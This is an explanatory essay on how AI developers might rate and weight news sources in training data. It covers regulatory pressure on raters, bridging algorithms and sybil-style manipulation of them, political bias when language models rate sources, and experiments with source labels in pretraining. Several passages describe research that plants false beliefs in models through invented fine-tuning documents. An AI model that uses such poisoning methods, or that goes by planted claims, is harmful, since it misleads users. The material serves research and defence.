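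In the latest ruling, Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's measures while the case continues, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm, but left it free to ask again. NewsGuard appealed. At the hearing on 6 October, its lawyer, Robert Corn-Revere, argued that "the First Amendment restrains governmental actors and protects private ones", according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026). Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges questioned NewsGuard about what harm it had suffered. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

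No court has yet decided whether the FTC retaliated against NewsGuard. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, did better with a similar complaint. A judge blocked the FTC's demand for the group's records in August 2025, and the D.C. Circuit refused to lift the block that October in *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025). One difference between the cases, according to Ferguson, is that Media Matters could identify the article it believed had led to the demand.

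### Pressure on Wikipedia and AI developers

Members of Congress have pressured Wikipedia too. In August 2025 two House Republicans, James Comer and Nancy Mace, asked the Wikimedia Foundation for records about organised attempts to bias articles. They also requested identifying details, such as IP addresses, of editors whom Wikipedia's arbitration committee had disciplined. In October Senator Ted Cruz asked the Foundation about left-wing bias and cited the perennial sources list, which rates CNN and MSNBC reliable but not Fox's political coverage.

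Organised manipulation did happen on Croatian Wikipedia, so Comer and Mace had a legitimate subject to investigate. But their request for editors' identities may lead volunteers who fear exposure to avoid disputes about powerful organisations. Cruz's question about the list is easier to answer without harming anyone, because editors already publish the ratings and the discussions behind them.

AI developers that sell to the US government face a different kind of pressure. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful about facts, acknowledge uncertainty and be politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the developer broke these rules,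 the developer may have to pay to remove the model.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to write the principles into their contracts and collect basic documents, including an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model or its data. Developers must give users a way to report answers that break the principles, but the guidance does not require them to hand over a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

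The order does not mention source ratings, and either side of a dispute about them could cite it. A developer who downgrades a site for its error rate can say that truthfulness requires it. If most of the downgraded sites share a political leaning, an official could call the result a partisan judgment. The developer's best defence is to publish the ratings and the reasons for them, which would also satisfy the order's exception for judgments that users can readily see.

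The definition in the advertising settlements would be more restrictive, because it counts even a finding that a story is false as a viewpoint. It binds only the advertising companies. Still, a developer with large government contracts might avoid any rating that had annoyed the administration. Outsiders would have trouble noticing, since developers seldom publish their source weights. A later administration could use the same contract terms against different ratings.

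### Protections against capture and pressure

Croatian Wikipedia and NewsGuard have nearly opposite weaknesses. Anyone willing to edit for long enough could gain influence on Croatian Wikipedia, and the people who broke the rules also heard the appeals. A large group of volunteers can't take over NewsGuard in this way, but it is one company with one set of owners and a few large customers. A regulator can put pressure on it without changing its scores, by demanding its files or restricting its clients.

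The Croatian Wikipedia case is an argument for separating the power to block people from the power to rate sources. Suppose an edition has 150 regular editors, of whom 20 belong to a faction. If all 20 vote in an open poll and only 15 others do, the faction wins. If the community instead draws nine editors at random to decide, the faction has a majority about 0.2% of the time. But if the faction's administrators have already blocked 100 of their opponents, only 50 editors remain in the draw, and the chance of a faction majority rises to about 25%. Random selection works only if somebody outside the faction reviews the blocks.

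An outside body should decide appeals by a set deadline, because the 2013 complaint had a public hearing and still achieved little for seven years. That body should also publish its reasons, since developers could check the specific periods and subjects named in the Croatian assessment but could learn nothing useful from the unexplained Serbian bans. Fake accounts helped the Croatian group, so outsiders should also be able to check who is voting, without making the voters' names public.

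A developer that buys ratings from a company like NewsGuard should use more than one supplier, preferably including one in another country that the same regulator can't reach. The contract should give the developer the rater's answer on each criterion, the date of the last review, and a list of any payments between the rater and the publishers it scores. If the rater closes or a government restricts it, the developer can keep using the dated answers while looking for a replacement.

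Pressure alone is no reason to distrust a rater. If developers lowered NewsGuard's weight because the FTC investigated it, any government could discredit a rater by opening a case. A developer should keep all old copies of the ratings and compare them with the new ratings after a lawsuit, a settlement or a change of owner. If the complaining outlets' scores rise soon afterwards and NewsGuard cites no improvement at those outlets in its written explanations, the developer should use the earlier scores until someone has checked a sample of the outlets' stories.

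## Rating sources with politically mixed panels

Conservative critics of NewsGuard and of Wikipedia's perennial sources list complain that right-leaning outlets get bad ratings more often than left-leaning ones. Having people from both sides rate the sources is one way to answer this complaint, but a mixed panel may also give one side's outlets more bad ratings.

### When a fair rule has unequal results

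In a 2024 Nature study, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues sampled 9,000 Twitter accounts that had shared political hashtags before the 2020 American election, half pro-Trump and half pro-Biden, according to MIT Sloan's *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (2024). By July 2021 Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group.

The Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Eight professional fact-checkers rated the quality of 60 sites for the study. Because critics often call fact-checkers biased, the researchers also collected ratings from politically balanced groups of laypeople. The gap between the two groups of accounts was about the same with those ratings. A rule against sharing low-quality news would therefore have affected the Trump group more, even if Twitter had applied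 it identically to everyone.

This doesn't show that Twitter was fair. The researchers say only that unequal suspensions are not evidence of bias one way or the other, and that people who post political hashtags are not typical Americans. The study also looked at what people shared, so it doesn't show whether a particular list of sources is fair.

Counting downgrades won't show whether a rater is biased. Suppose a rater downgrades more right-leaning than left-leaning sites on a list with 100 of each. The right might have more unreliable sites and the rater might be neutral, or both sides might have equally many and the rater might be biased against the right.

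| | Neutral rater: left | Neutral rater: right | Biased rater: left | Biased rater: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable sites | 10 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Unreliable sites downgraded | 9 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Sound sites | 90 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| Sound sites downgraded | 9 | 6 | 0 | 24 |
| All downgrades | 18 | 42 | 18 | 42 |

The totals are identical, but the raters differ in the share of sound sites they downgraded. The neutral rater downgraded 10% on both sides, while the biased one downgraded 0% on the left and 30% on the right. To estimate that share, someone has to check a random sample of all the sites. Checking only the downgraded ones would make the neutral rater look biased against the left, because half of its downgrades there are mistakes (9 of 18), compared with one in seven on the right (6 of 42).

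### Asking readers of both parties

Checking news sites takes skilled labour, and people may distrust whoever does it. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) tested whether ordinary readers could do the job. In two online surveys, 1,010 and 970 participants rated how familiar they were with 60 news sites and how much they trusted them. The sites were mainstream outlets, hyperpartisan sites, and sites that published fabricated stories. The researchers gave Democrats' and Republicans' ratings equal weight, regardless of how many of each took part.

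With one exception, every mainstream outlet scored higher than every hyperpartisan or fake news site in both surveys. The balanced ratings correlated at 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers. MIT News' *Want to squelch fake news?* gives the parties' average trust in one of the surveys, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column is the simple average of the two parties' scores.

| Outlets | Democrats | Republicans | Equal weights |
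|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream outlets | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Fox News | 2.4 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Hyperpartisan sites | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fake news sites | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The panel was good at spotting the worst sites, and partisanship made surprisingly little difference to those ratings. Republicans trusted MSNBC more than Breitbart, a hyperpartisan site on their own side, and Democrats trusted Fox more than Daily Kos.

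The panel was much less useful for finer distinctions. Fox scored above the mainstream average because Republicans liked it more than Democrats disliked it, which has little to do with how well it checks its facts. The panel also gave hyperpartisan and fake news sites the same average, so its scores can't separate a slanted source from one that invents stories. As Nieman Lab pointed out, the panel's ratings correlated highly with fact-checkers' ratings largely because both groups rated the worst sites very low. The two groups disagreed much more when only mainstream outlets were compared.

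### The penalty for being unknown

Participants gave low ratings to sites they had never heard of. This improved the panel's results, since most people haven't heard of most fake news sites. In January 2018 Facebook planned to count only ratings from readers who knew the outlet. That makes the results worse, because the people who know a fake news site are, in Rand's words, "by and large, the people who like fake news". In *Crowdsourcing Judgments of News Source Quality*, an earlier version of the work, Pennycook and Rand (2018) found that 30% of the mainstream outlets fell below the most trusted fake news site once they excluded raters who didn't know the outlet.

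The same suspicion hurts a careful local paper or a new specialist site. Pennycook and Rand suggest showing people some of an outlet's articles before they rate it. This would help even more with an outlet that has recently declined. Raters who see only the name CNET will presumably rate the site as they remember it, so their scores will be as out of date as the reputations they are supposed to correct. Reading ten articles from last month would give them a chance to notice the decline.

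The surveys covered only Americans, and Rand did not know whether the results would hold in other countries. In a country where the government controls the best-known outlets, penalizing unknown outlets would hurt the independent ones.

### How well expert raters agree

A developer could instead combine several sets of expert ratings and hope that the raters' biases cancel out. In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six such sets, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check, which together covered 11,520 web domains. Correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, which the researchers describe as substantial agreement about which sites are better than others.

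The sets differ much more on where the line between good and bad falls. In one set, 80% of sites scored below 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in another only 29% did, partly because the two sets covered different sites. Fox News scored 0.57 from NewsGuard, 0.58 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.61 from the rating company Ad Fontes Media. A developer with a cut-off of 0.60 would drop Fox using either of the first two scores and keep it using the third. A developer who changes suppliers therefore has to reset the cut-off too.

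Raters who agree well overall can also differ widely on single sites. Common Dreams, a left-leaning site, scored 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check but 0.03 from a panel of fact-checkers. A developer should look into a source like that before using the average of its scores.

Lin and colleagues combined the sets into one score for each domain, leaving out NewsGuard for licensing reasons. They suggest recalculating the scores regularly, since a falling score could show that a site is getting worse. That works only if the original raters keep revisiting their ratings. Combining the sets also weakens one rater's bias, but not a bias they all share, as the researchers acknowledge.

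### How bridging works

Giving two parties equal weight requires knowing every rater's party, and many people belong to neither. X, as Twitter is now called, has a method that works out from the ratings themselves who tends to disagree with whom. In its Community Notes programme, users write short notes correcting misleading posts, and X shows a note publicly only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. This is called bridging. X uses it for notes, but the same formula could rate sources. The rating that rater u should give source s is

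predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_s + f_u·f_s

Here μ is the general level of all ratings, and i_u is how generous this rater is. The rater's position on a line that usually runs from the political left to the right is f_u, and the source's position on the same line is f_s. The product of f_u and f_s is positive if the rater and source are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides, so it accounts for approval that comes from shared politics. The source's score, i_s, is the approval that political leaning does not explain. Software finds the values that bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the real ones.

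Suppose 100 people rate two sources from 0 to 1. Ninety lean one way, so f_u = 1, and ten lean the other, so f_u = −1. To keep the arithmetic simple, μ and every i_u are zero. The larger group gives source A 0.9 and the smaller group gives it 0.1. The formula then requires

i_A + f_A = 0.9
i_A − f_A = 0.1

Adding the two lines gives 2i_A = 1.0, so A's score is 0.5 and its position is 0.4. Both groups rate source B at 0.6, so its score is 0.6 and its position is zero.

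| | Larger group (90) | Smaller group (10) | Average | Bridging score, i_s | Position, f_s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| Source B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

An ordinary average puts A well ahead, but bridging puts B ahead. Recruiting more people from the larger group would raise A's average but not its bridging score. If the split were 99 to 1, A's average would rise to 0.89 and its bridging score would still be 0.5. A faction that filled a panel with its own supporters, as happened with votes on Croatian Wikipedia, would therefore gain nothing under bridging as long as they all rated like supporters.

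The result depends on putting the neutral point halfway between the two groups. If it were at the average rater's position instead, the groups would be at 0.2 and −1.8, and A's score would be 0.82 again. The formula fits the ratings equally well either way. Community Notes chooses between such solutions by regularisation, which penalises large values. A developer who wants the two sides to count equally should openly set the neutral point at the midpoint rather than leave it to the regularisation settings.

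Regularisation also stops a handful of ratings from producing an extreme score. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works as if every note began with about nine ratings of zero. With k real ratings that average r after the other terms are taken out, the score is

i = r × k / (k + 9)

X requires a score of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions. Under this rule source B, with an average of 0.6, would score only 0.32 after ten ratings and would need 18 to reach 0.40. Obscure sources would again be at a disadvantage, this time because the formula lowers the scores of sources with few ratings.

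### Speed and coverage

X published 91,670 (10.7%) of the 857,256 notes that people wrote between November 2025 and August 2026. Published notes often appear after most people who will see the post have already seen it. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average delay of 26 hours in data up to January 2025.

Delay matters less for rating sources, since a newspaper's standards rarely collapse overnight, but a lack of raters is a bigger problem. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 unpublished notes that had passed every other main test but scored too low. A third of them already had good enough ratings and only needed more. Many would never get them, because 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings that counted after their first day. People on X rate whatever they come across, so notes on popular posts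 get most of the attention. A panel for sources should assign sources to its members, or the obscure ones won't get enough ratings.

Small languages have the same problem. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) found that X publishes 7.76% of notes in Greek, below the global rate of 10.85%. When they compared notes with equal numbers of ratings, the Greek figure rose to 11.68%. The formula scored Greek notes normally, but too few people rated them. Hindi was the only language that stayed below the global rate after this adjustment.

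### Manipulation

Bridging protects against a crowd that votes openly for its own side, but not against people who pretend to be on the other side. In the example above, each member of the smaller group has nine times as much influence on the score as each member of the larger group. The best strategy for someone promoting source A would therefore be to open accounts that rate like the smaller group for a while, then use them to approve A.

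*Gaming Consensus* (2026) tested this kind of attack on X's historical data. Under the formula alone, attackers could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold with fewer than ten ratings. As part of the same work, X added a check that uses ratings from a sample of users it picks, so an attacker can't choose which notes to rate.

Blocking a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. Truong and colleagues ran X's published algorithm on simulated ratings, including some from "bad raters" who marked down any note they thought was helpful. X filters out people whose ratings are often out of line with the final results. This worked while bad raters were rare, but when about 12% of raters consistently behaved this way, their ratings shifted the consensus so far that the filter no longer removed them, and the algorithm published none of the helpful notes. These were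 simulations, and 12% of a large programme would be a great many people, but on a panel of 50 it would be six.

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is stronger in every respect than the evidence for five notes that X had already accepted. In a replay of X's data, adding this rule to the current system would have published 39% more notes. A single established account could then block 5.6% of the notes it targeted, down from 24.4%, but a group of five could promote 17.7% of their targets, up from 4.0%. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on which error is worse, and for a source of medical advice, wrongly promoting it is probably worse than wrongly blocking it.

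Scores can also change after publication. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that some notes disappear because a small group of raters with different views marks them down once they are displayed. Those raters may be catching a bad note or defending their side, and the ratings look much the same either way. A news story about a source would probably draw similar raters to it, so a developer should find out who caused a sudden drop before acting on it.

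Meta asked the Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, where to introduce its own version of the programme. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* recommends that Meta initially leave out countries with a history of large coordinated disinformation networks. A developer who recruits a panel in such a country would face the same networks.

### When the parties disagree about a true claim

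Bridging rewards sources that both sides accept, but some accurate reporting is accepted by only one side. If source C reports accurately on a subject that divides the parties, one side might rate it 1 and the other 0. Source D publishes harmless filler that everybody rates 0.5. The formula gives both sources a score of 0.5. They differ only in position, which is 0.5 for C and 0 for D, and C would fail X's second condition for being too partisan.

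Andreou and Sirivianos found signs of something like this on X. They fitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings but placed every rater and note on two scales instead of one. The first scale turned out to run from left to right. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies, official statistics and mainstream news. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second scale and 11.7% of those that caused the most. A note that cites a health agency on vaccines could easily be among those that caused the most.

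This is strong evidence that disagreement about institutions is associated with rejection, but not that X rejected true notes. The researchers did not check whether the notes were accurate, and they accept that some may have been less helpful. The rejected notes also scored low whether the formula had one line or two, so adding a second line would not get them accepted, though it would show that one group of raters supported them and another did not. The Oversight Board had a similar worry about countries where politics, religion, ethnicity and language divide people in different ways. A note there could gain support from two factions of the majority and still mislead people about a minority.

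Other evidence suggests that the objection is not decisive. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that Community Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented on X. Each note needed support from raters who usually disagree, so some people must have accepted corrections of their own side. The researchers conclude that political bias can't explain the gap. That goes slightly too far, because bridging can reject bad notes but can't make up for good notes that nobody wrote. Volunteers choose which posts to write about, and Laprevotte cites research showing that they disproportionately pick posts they disagree with.

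Accurate notes on divisive subjects can win approval from both sides and be shown. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But a study that Truong and colleagues cite found that X never showed the accurate note on 74% of the misleading posts that had one. Approval from both sides is therefore fairly good evidence for a source, and the lack of it is weak evidence against one.

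A developer should therefore keep both a source's score and its position. If the score is low and the position is near zero, both sides distrust the source, and a downgrade is probably right once someone has confirmed the problem in a sample of its stories. If the position is far from zero, the panel has shown only that the source is contested. More votes won't settle whether it is accurate, but court records, original documents and a check of randomly chosen articles might.

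Some sources should not go to a lay panel. Andreou and Sirivianos cite research in which crowds' credibility ratings matched journalism experts' ratings more closely than scientists' ratings. Readers can often tell whether a headline fits its story, but few can judge whether a medical journal reviewed a paper properly.

### Language models as raters

A language model can rate sources faster and more cheaply than a human panel. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023, later extended to models from 2024) reports how nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rated 7,523 news sites from 0 to 1. Yang and Menczer gave the models only each site's web address, allowed them to answer that a site was unfamiliar, and compared the answers with the combined expert ratings that Lin and colleagues had assembled.

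On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, their average rank correlation with the experts was only moderate, at 0.50. This can't be compared fairly with the balanced lay panel's 0.90, because the panel's 60 sites included many obvious fakes, which are easy to rank. Smaller models were more likely than larger ones to rate an unfamiliar site instead of responding that they lacked information about it. Five of the nine models misidentified aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, as the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

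The models agreed much more closely with one another, at 0.79. Yang and Menczer suspect this is because the models learned from much of the same text. If so, high ratings from nine models are closer to one independent opinion than to nine.

The test of political bias subtracted the experts' rating from the model's for 2,683 sites whose audiences' political leanings were known. Seven of the nine models overrated left-leaning sites compared with right-leaning ones. Because the test uses the experts' ratings as its baseline, it understates the models' leftward bias if the experts lean left and overstates it if they lean right.

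Telling a model what its politics were changed its ratings.

| Instruction to the model | Effect on its ratings |
|---|---|
| None | Seven of nine models favoured left-leaning sites |
| "You identify as a Democrat" | Eight favoured left-leaning sites |
| "You identify as an Independent" | Four favoured left-leaning sites, and five showed no significant bias |
| "You identify as a Republican" | All nine favoured right-leaning sites |

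A search tool that adapted to its user's politics could therefore rate different newspapers as trustworthy for different users, without anyone having decided that it should.

Yang and Menczer also simulated a mixed panel by averaging one model's ratings as a Democrat, an Independent and a Republican. In most cases the average was more accurate than the Democratic or Republican ratings alone, but hardly more accurate than the Independent ones. A real Republican may know about an error that a Democrat missed, but a model playing a Republican has the same information as when it plays a Democrat and only imitates how Republicans tend to judge it.

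These models are now old, but newer kinds of model also rate publishers by name. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports, from experiments covering eight outlets, that vision-language models, which read images as well as text, have built-in associations between news brands and credibility. The paper warns that somebody could exploit this by attaching a trusted name to other material.

A model asked to rate a source by name alone is a particularly poor judge of one that has declined, because it learned the source's reputation from training text, much of it written before the decline. If a developer used the model's ratings to weight the next model's training text, the old reputation would carry over without new evidence. A model is more useful as an assistant that compares a source's recent articles with court records or original documents, because people can then check its findings.

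## Pretraining experiments: teaching a model where text came from

A developer who has decided to downgrade a source can remove its text before the next training run, train on it less often, or keep it and add a source label, such as a web address, identifying where each document came from. The first two options only require lowering the source's weight in the sampling formula. With labels, the model can learn for itself how well a source's text fits with the rest of its training data.

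### What each treatment loses

Removing a source's text from the training data also removes the record of what the source claimed. Suppose a developer deletes everything the CDC has published on vaccines and autism since November 2025. If a parent asks about the page the CDC rewrote that month, the model can explain what is wrong with it only if other documents in the training data described it. News reports and medical associations did describe that page, usually with a rebuttal. An obscure site's claims seldom get such coverage, so the model probably couldn't explain what is wrong with them.

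Removing sources can also leave too little text. Matlin and colleagues cite experiments in which developers had limited text and trained models on it repeatedly. Unfiltered text eventually gave better results than a filtered selection, because the models had learned all they could from the smaller selection. Removing one newspaper makes no difference to a corpus of trillions of tokens, but it might in a language with few newspapers.

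Sampling a source less keeps some of everything, but it probably does more damage to rare facts, such as a local paper's only report on a council meeting, than to repeated claims, such as a false one that the paper promoted for years. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models on invented biographies. The models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter (a number adjusted in training) when each fact appeared 1,000 times, but only about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

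A model can still learn a false claim after a large cut in the training data that repeats it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) taught a model with 70 billion parameters false facts, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They used fine-tuning, a shorter round of training after pretraining, on up to 40,000 invented documents per fact. The model usually began to give the false answer after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The table applies those figures to a hypothetical site with 40,000 pages that repeat one plausible falsehood.

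| Treatment | Pages the model trains on | Can it learn the falsehood? | What it knows of the site's claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 0 | Only from other sites | Only what others reported |
| Sample at a quarter | 10,000 | Probably | Mostly the claims the site repeated |
| Keep with a label | 40,000 | Yes, though perhaps as something this site says | Nearly everything, with the site's name |

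The thresholds are probably higher in pretraining, because documents supporting the false fact would be a tiny fraction of a full corpus and would compete with accurate accounts. In the fine-tuning runs, they made up half of the documents.

### What quality filters miss

These experiments are needed because most of the usual quality filters don't check whether a page is false. FineWeb-Edu, a popular English corpus, keeps pages that a classifier rates at least 3 out of 5 for educational value. The classifier was trained on more than 400,000 pages scored by a Llama model. A page that explains a false claim clearly, defines its terms and cites studies looks much like a good lesson. The Llama model may have given obvious nonsense low scores, but it couldn't detect subtle errors or errors about events after its training. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer StepFun,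 describes a filter that combines six scorers, but a false page can pass all six if none of them checks facts.

Polished writing may even make a model more likely to accept a false page. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the technical language in their invented documents with everyday words, the model accepted the false facts somewhat less often on some tests. They warn that the rewriting also made the documents more generic, so vocabulary may not fully explain the difference.

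### Can a model learn which source to trust?

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this with invented sources. They gave famous people random strings of letters as aliases, then fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

The first stage trained the model on definitions that linked an alias such as "xyz" to a person such as Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about the aliases. Each definition began with one of two tags. The aliases and tags were random strings. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers, so if one linked "xyz" to Cleopatra, the answer about xyz's occupation was "queen". Definitions with the unreliable tag never agreed with the answers.

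In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases, with no questions or answers. All of these definitions were correct, so the tags were the model's only basis for treating them differently. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new aliases better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. The model learned to predict the wording of both kinds of definition equally well, but it made less use of the ones with the unreliable tag.

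In another version of the experiment, the researchers varied how often the tags correctly indicated whether a definition was true. When the tags were uninformative, the model ignored them. When they were correct 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the mostly reliable tag more than true definitions with the mostly unreliable one, even though the questions and answers in its training text contradicted the false definitions. A newspaper with a long record of accuracy could benefit from the same effect when it starts making things up.

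The setting was very artificial, and the effect became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. On one test, the model did better with a tag it had never seen than with the reliable tag, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also haven't settled on an explanation for the main effect. The effect weakened when the model processed more examples before each adjustment to its parameters, but the model's overall performance also got worse.

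Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect and did not find one. Rewriting their false documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference to whether the model accepted the false facts. They had also put the same marker at the start of every false document and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages without it. This kept the model from raising the false fact in unrelated conversations, but the model still gave the false answer when asked a relevant question without the marker.

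The two results are compatible. In the alias experiment, the training text showed that one tag was unreliable. The fine-tuning documents contained no such evidence about the marker or any of the institutions, so they gave the model no basis for discounting them. A label on a degraded source may therefore do little unless the corpus also contains text that contradicts the source.

### Web addresses in pretraining

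Allen-Zhu and Li had earlier found that a label could help a model pick out useful text. They mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk, which consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared too rarely for the model to remember. Although the model still saw each useful biography 100 times, it stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. When the researchers put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, the model stored half as much as it did without the junk, a tenfold improvement. They suggest that domain names such as wikipedia.org could have the same effect in real corpora, without anyone telling the model which domains are good.

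The junk was not false, however, and did harm because its facts hardly ever came up again. When the researchers used junk about only 1,000 people, repeated over and over, the model learned the useful biographies as well as before. The marker thus helped the model find information that recurs, and a lie that a propaganda site repeats in thousands of articles recurs too.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) tested domain names on real web text. Its method, MeCo, puts the domain name before each document for the first 90% of training. The model receives the name as input but isn't trained to predict it. The last 10% of training omits the names so that the model also works without them. The table gives the results for models with 1.6 billion parameters.

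| Training | Tokens (billions) | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 | 55.7 |
| Standard, on text that a classifier preferred | 160 | 56.0 |
| Standard, with more text | 240 | 56.7 |
| MeCo | 160 | 56.7 |

MeCo therefore matched standard training with a third less text. It also helped at the other model sizes tested, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, and on two other corpora. The final phase without names was essential. A model trained with names throughout scored 28.8 on a science test without them, compared with 42.7 for the standard model. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment, though they estimate that chance variation was small.

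Labels also let the researchers steer the finished model by putting an address before a question. On a test of common sense, the model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with factmonster.com, a trivia site. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also worked. Putting Wikipedia's address first made the model's text much less toxic.

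The model may have learned which sites are reliable, but an address also predicts style and subject, and a trivia site's pages resemble test questions. After replacing the addresses with meaningless codes, the researchers concluded that labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A model needs this grouping to learn a source's record, but these tests don't show that the model learned one.

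### Which labels help

In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several kinds of label on FineWeb-Edu. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, labelling 90% of the text throughout training. The table shows average scores on nine tests, run without labels and with either zero or five worked examples in the prompt.

| Label in training | No examples | Five examples |
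|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 46.9 | 47.8 |
| Quality score | 45.8 | 46.6 |
| Topic and format | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| Address and quality score | 45.8 | 46.1 |
| Address, topic and format | 46.0 | 46.7 |
| MeCo | 46.2 | 46.7 |

With five examples, the model trained on full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the unlabelled model's result at 100 billion. Without examples, it had almost no advantage. Quality scores and topics did not speed up training, and adding either to the address cancelled its benefit. Topic labels still helped steer what the finished model wrote about.

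The researchers could not reproduce MeCo's gain, perhaps because they used different text, models and testing software. The two groups agree that including some form of web address helps, but disagree on whether the domain name alone is enough.

The same group later revised its finding on the other labels. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that the earlier quality scores and topics had been too coarse, with only three quality grades left after filtering. With quality scores given to one decimal place, the model again matched the 100-billion-token result after 60 billion tokens. With detailed topic descriptions, it did so after 80 billion. Combining the address with the finer quality score sped up early training but gave no added benefit by the end.

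They also found that addresses help for a less interesting reason, which is that the end of an address often summarises the page, so the model can partly copy its next words from it. A model's attention to a label doesn't show that it uses the information either, because much of the attention went to the opening "https://", which contains no information about the document.

More recently, *Step 3.5 Flash* describes training a released model with 196 billion parameters on documents that each had their content type, language, domain and source placed before the text. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was also trained to predict these labels, a practice that Gao and colleagues had found slightly harmful in preliminary tests. After that, it received them only as input.

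### When labels hurt

A model that always sees labels in training may not learn to work without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with artificial languages. Each sentence followed one of 32 grammars, built from five choices, each between two sets of rules. Half of the training sentences came with labels that revealed some or all of these choices. The researchers then gave the models the beginnings of new sentences, without labels, and counted how often the models completed them grammatically.

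| Choices revealed by the label | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| All five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

The models trained with detailed labels couldn't infer which grammar applied from a short prompt. With a longer prompt, they did about as well as the model trained without labels, or better. This fits the finding that web addresses helped only when the prompt contained five examples.

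People often ask chatbots short questions that don't mention a source. A model that depends on labels to tell a tabloid's claims from a medical journal's may mix them up when a user asks whether a food causes cancer. A corpus is far more varied than 32 grammars, so the failure is unlikely to be as complete. Still, a developer should test a labelled model on short questions about claims that only its bad sources make.

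### One name for good and bad years

A source label could let a model form its own estimate of a source, so the developer would not have to adopt anyone's rating, but that estimate might not reflect accuracy. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models changed their answers when a source contradicted them. The changes correlated slightly with the source's popularity (0.07) and even less with its reliability (0.03). Newer and larger models were better at telling true claims from false ones, but no better at weighing sources. The changes correlated more strongly with the models' own opinions of the sources (0.46), so much of the problem was that those opinions were wrong.

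A learned estimate can also be politically slanted, as Yang and Menczer's tests showed. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that, among sites NewsGuard considered reliable, three models marked down right-leaning sites much more often than other reliable sites. A developer who relies on labels should check for this, because nobody else would have a published list to inspect.

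If the label contained only a domain name, even an accurate estimate would be an average over everything published under that domain. The label "cnet.com" would cover both CNET's reviews from 2015 and its AI-written finance articles, and "cdc.gov" would cover both versions of the page on autism. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) notes that earlier work identified a similar weakness in giving a whole source a single rating, since a source's credibility depends on the subject of the claim.

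A better label might contain the domain, the topic and the period of publication. Suppose a site published 9,000 articles before its decline, 1% of them false, and 1,000 afterwards, 20% of them false. Of the later articles, 400 are about health, and these include 180 of the 200 false ones.

| Label on a recent health article | Articles with that label | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | 10,000 | 2.9% |
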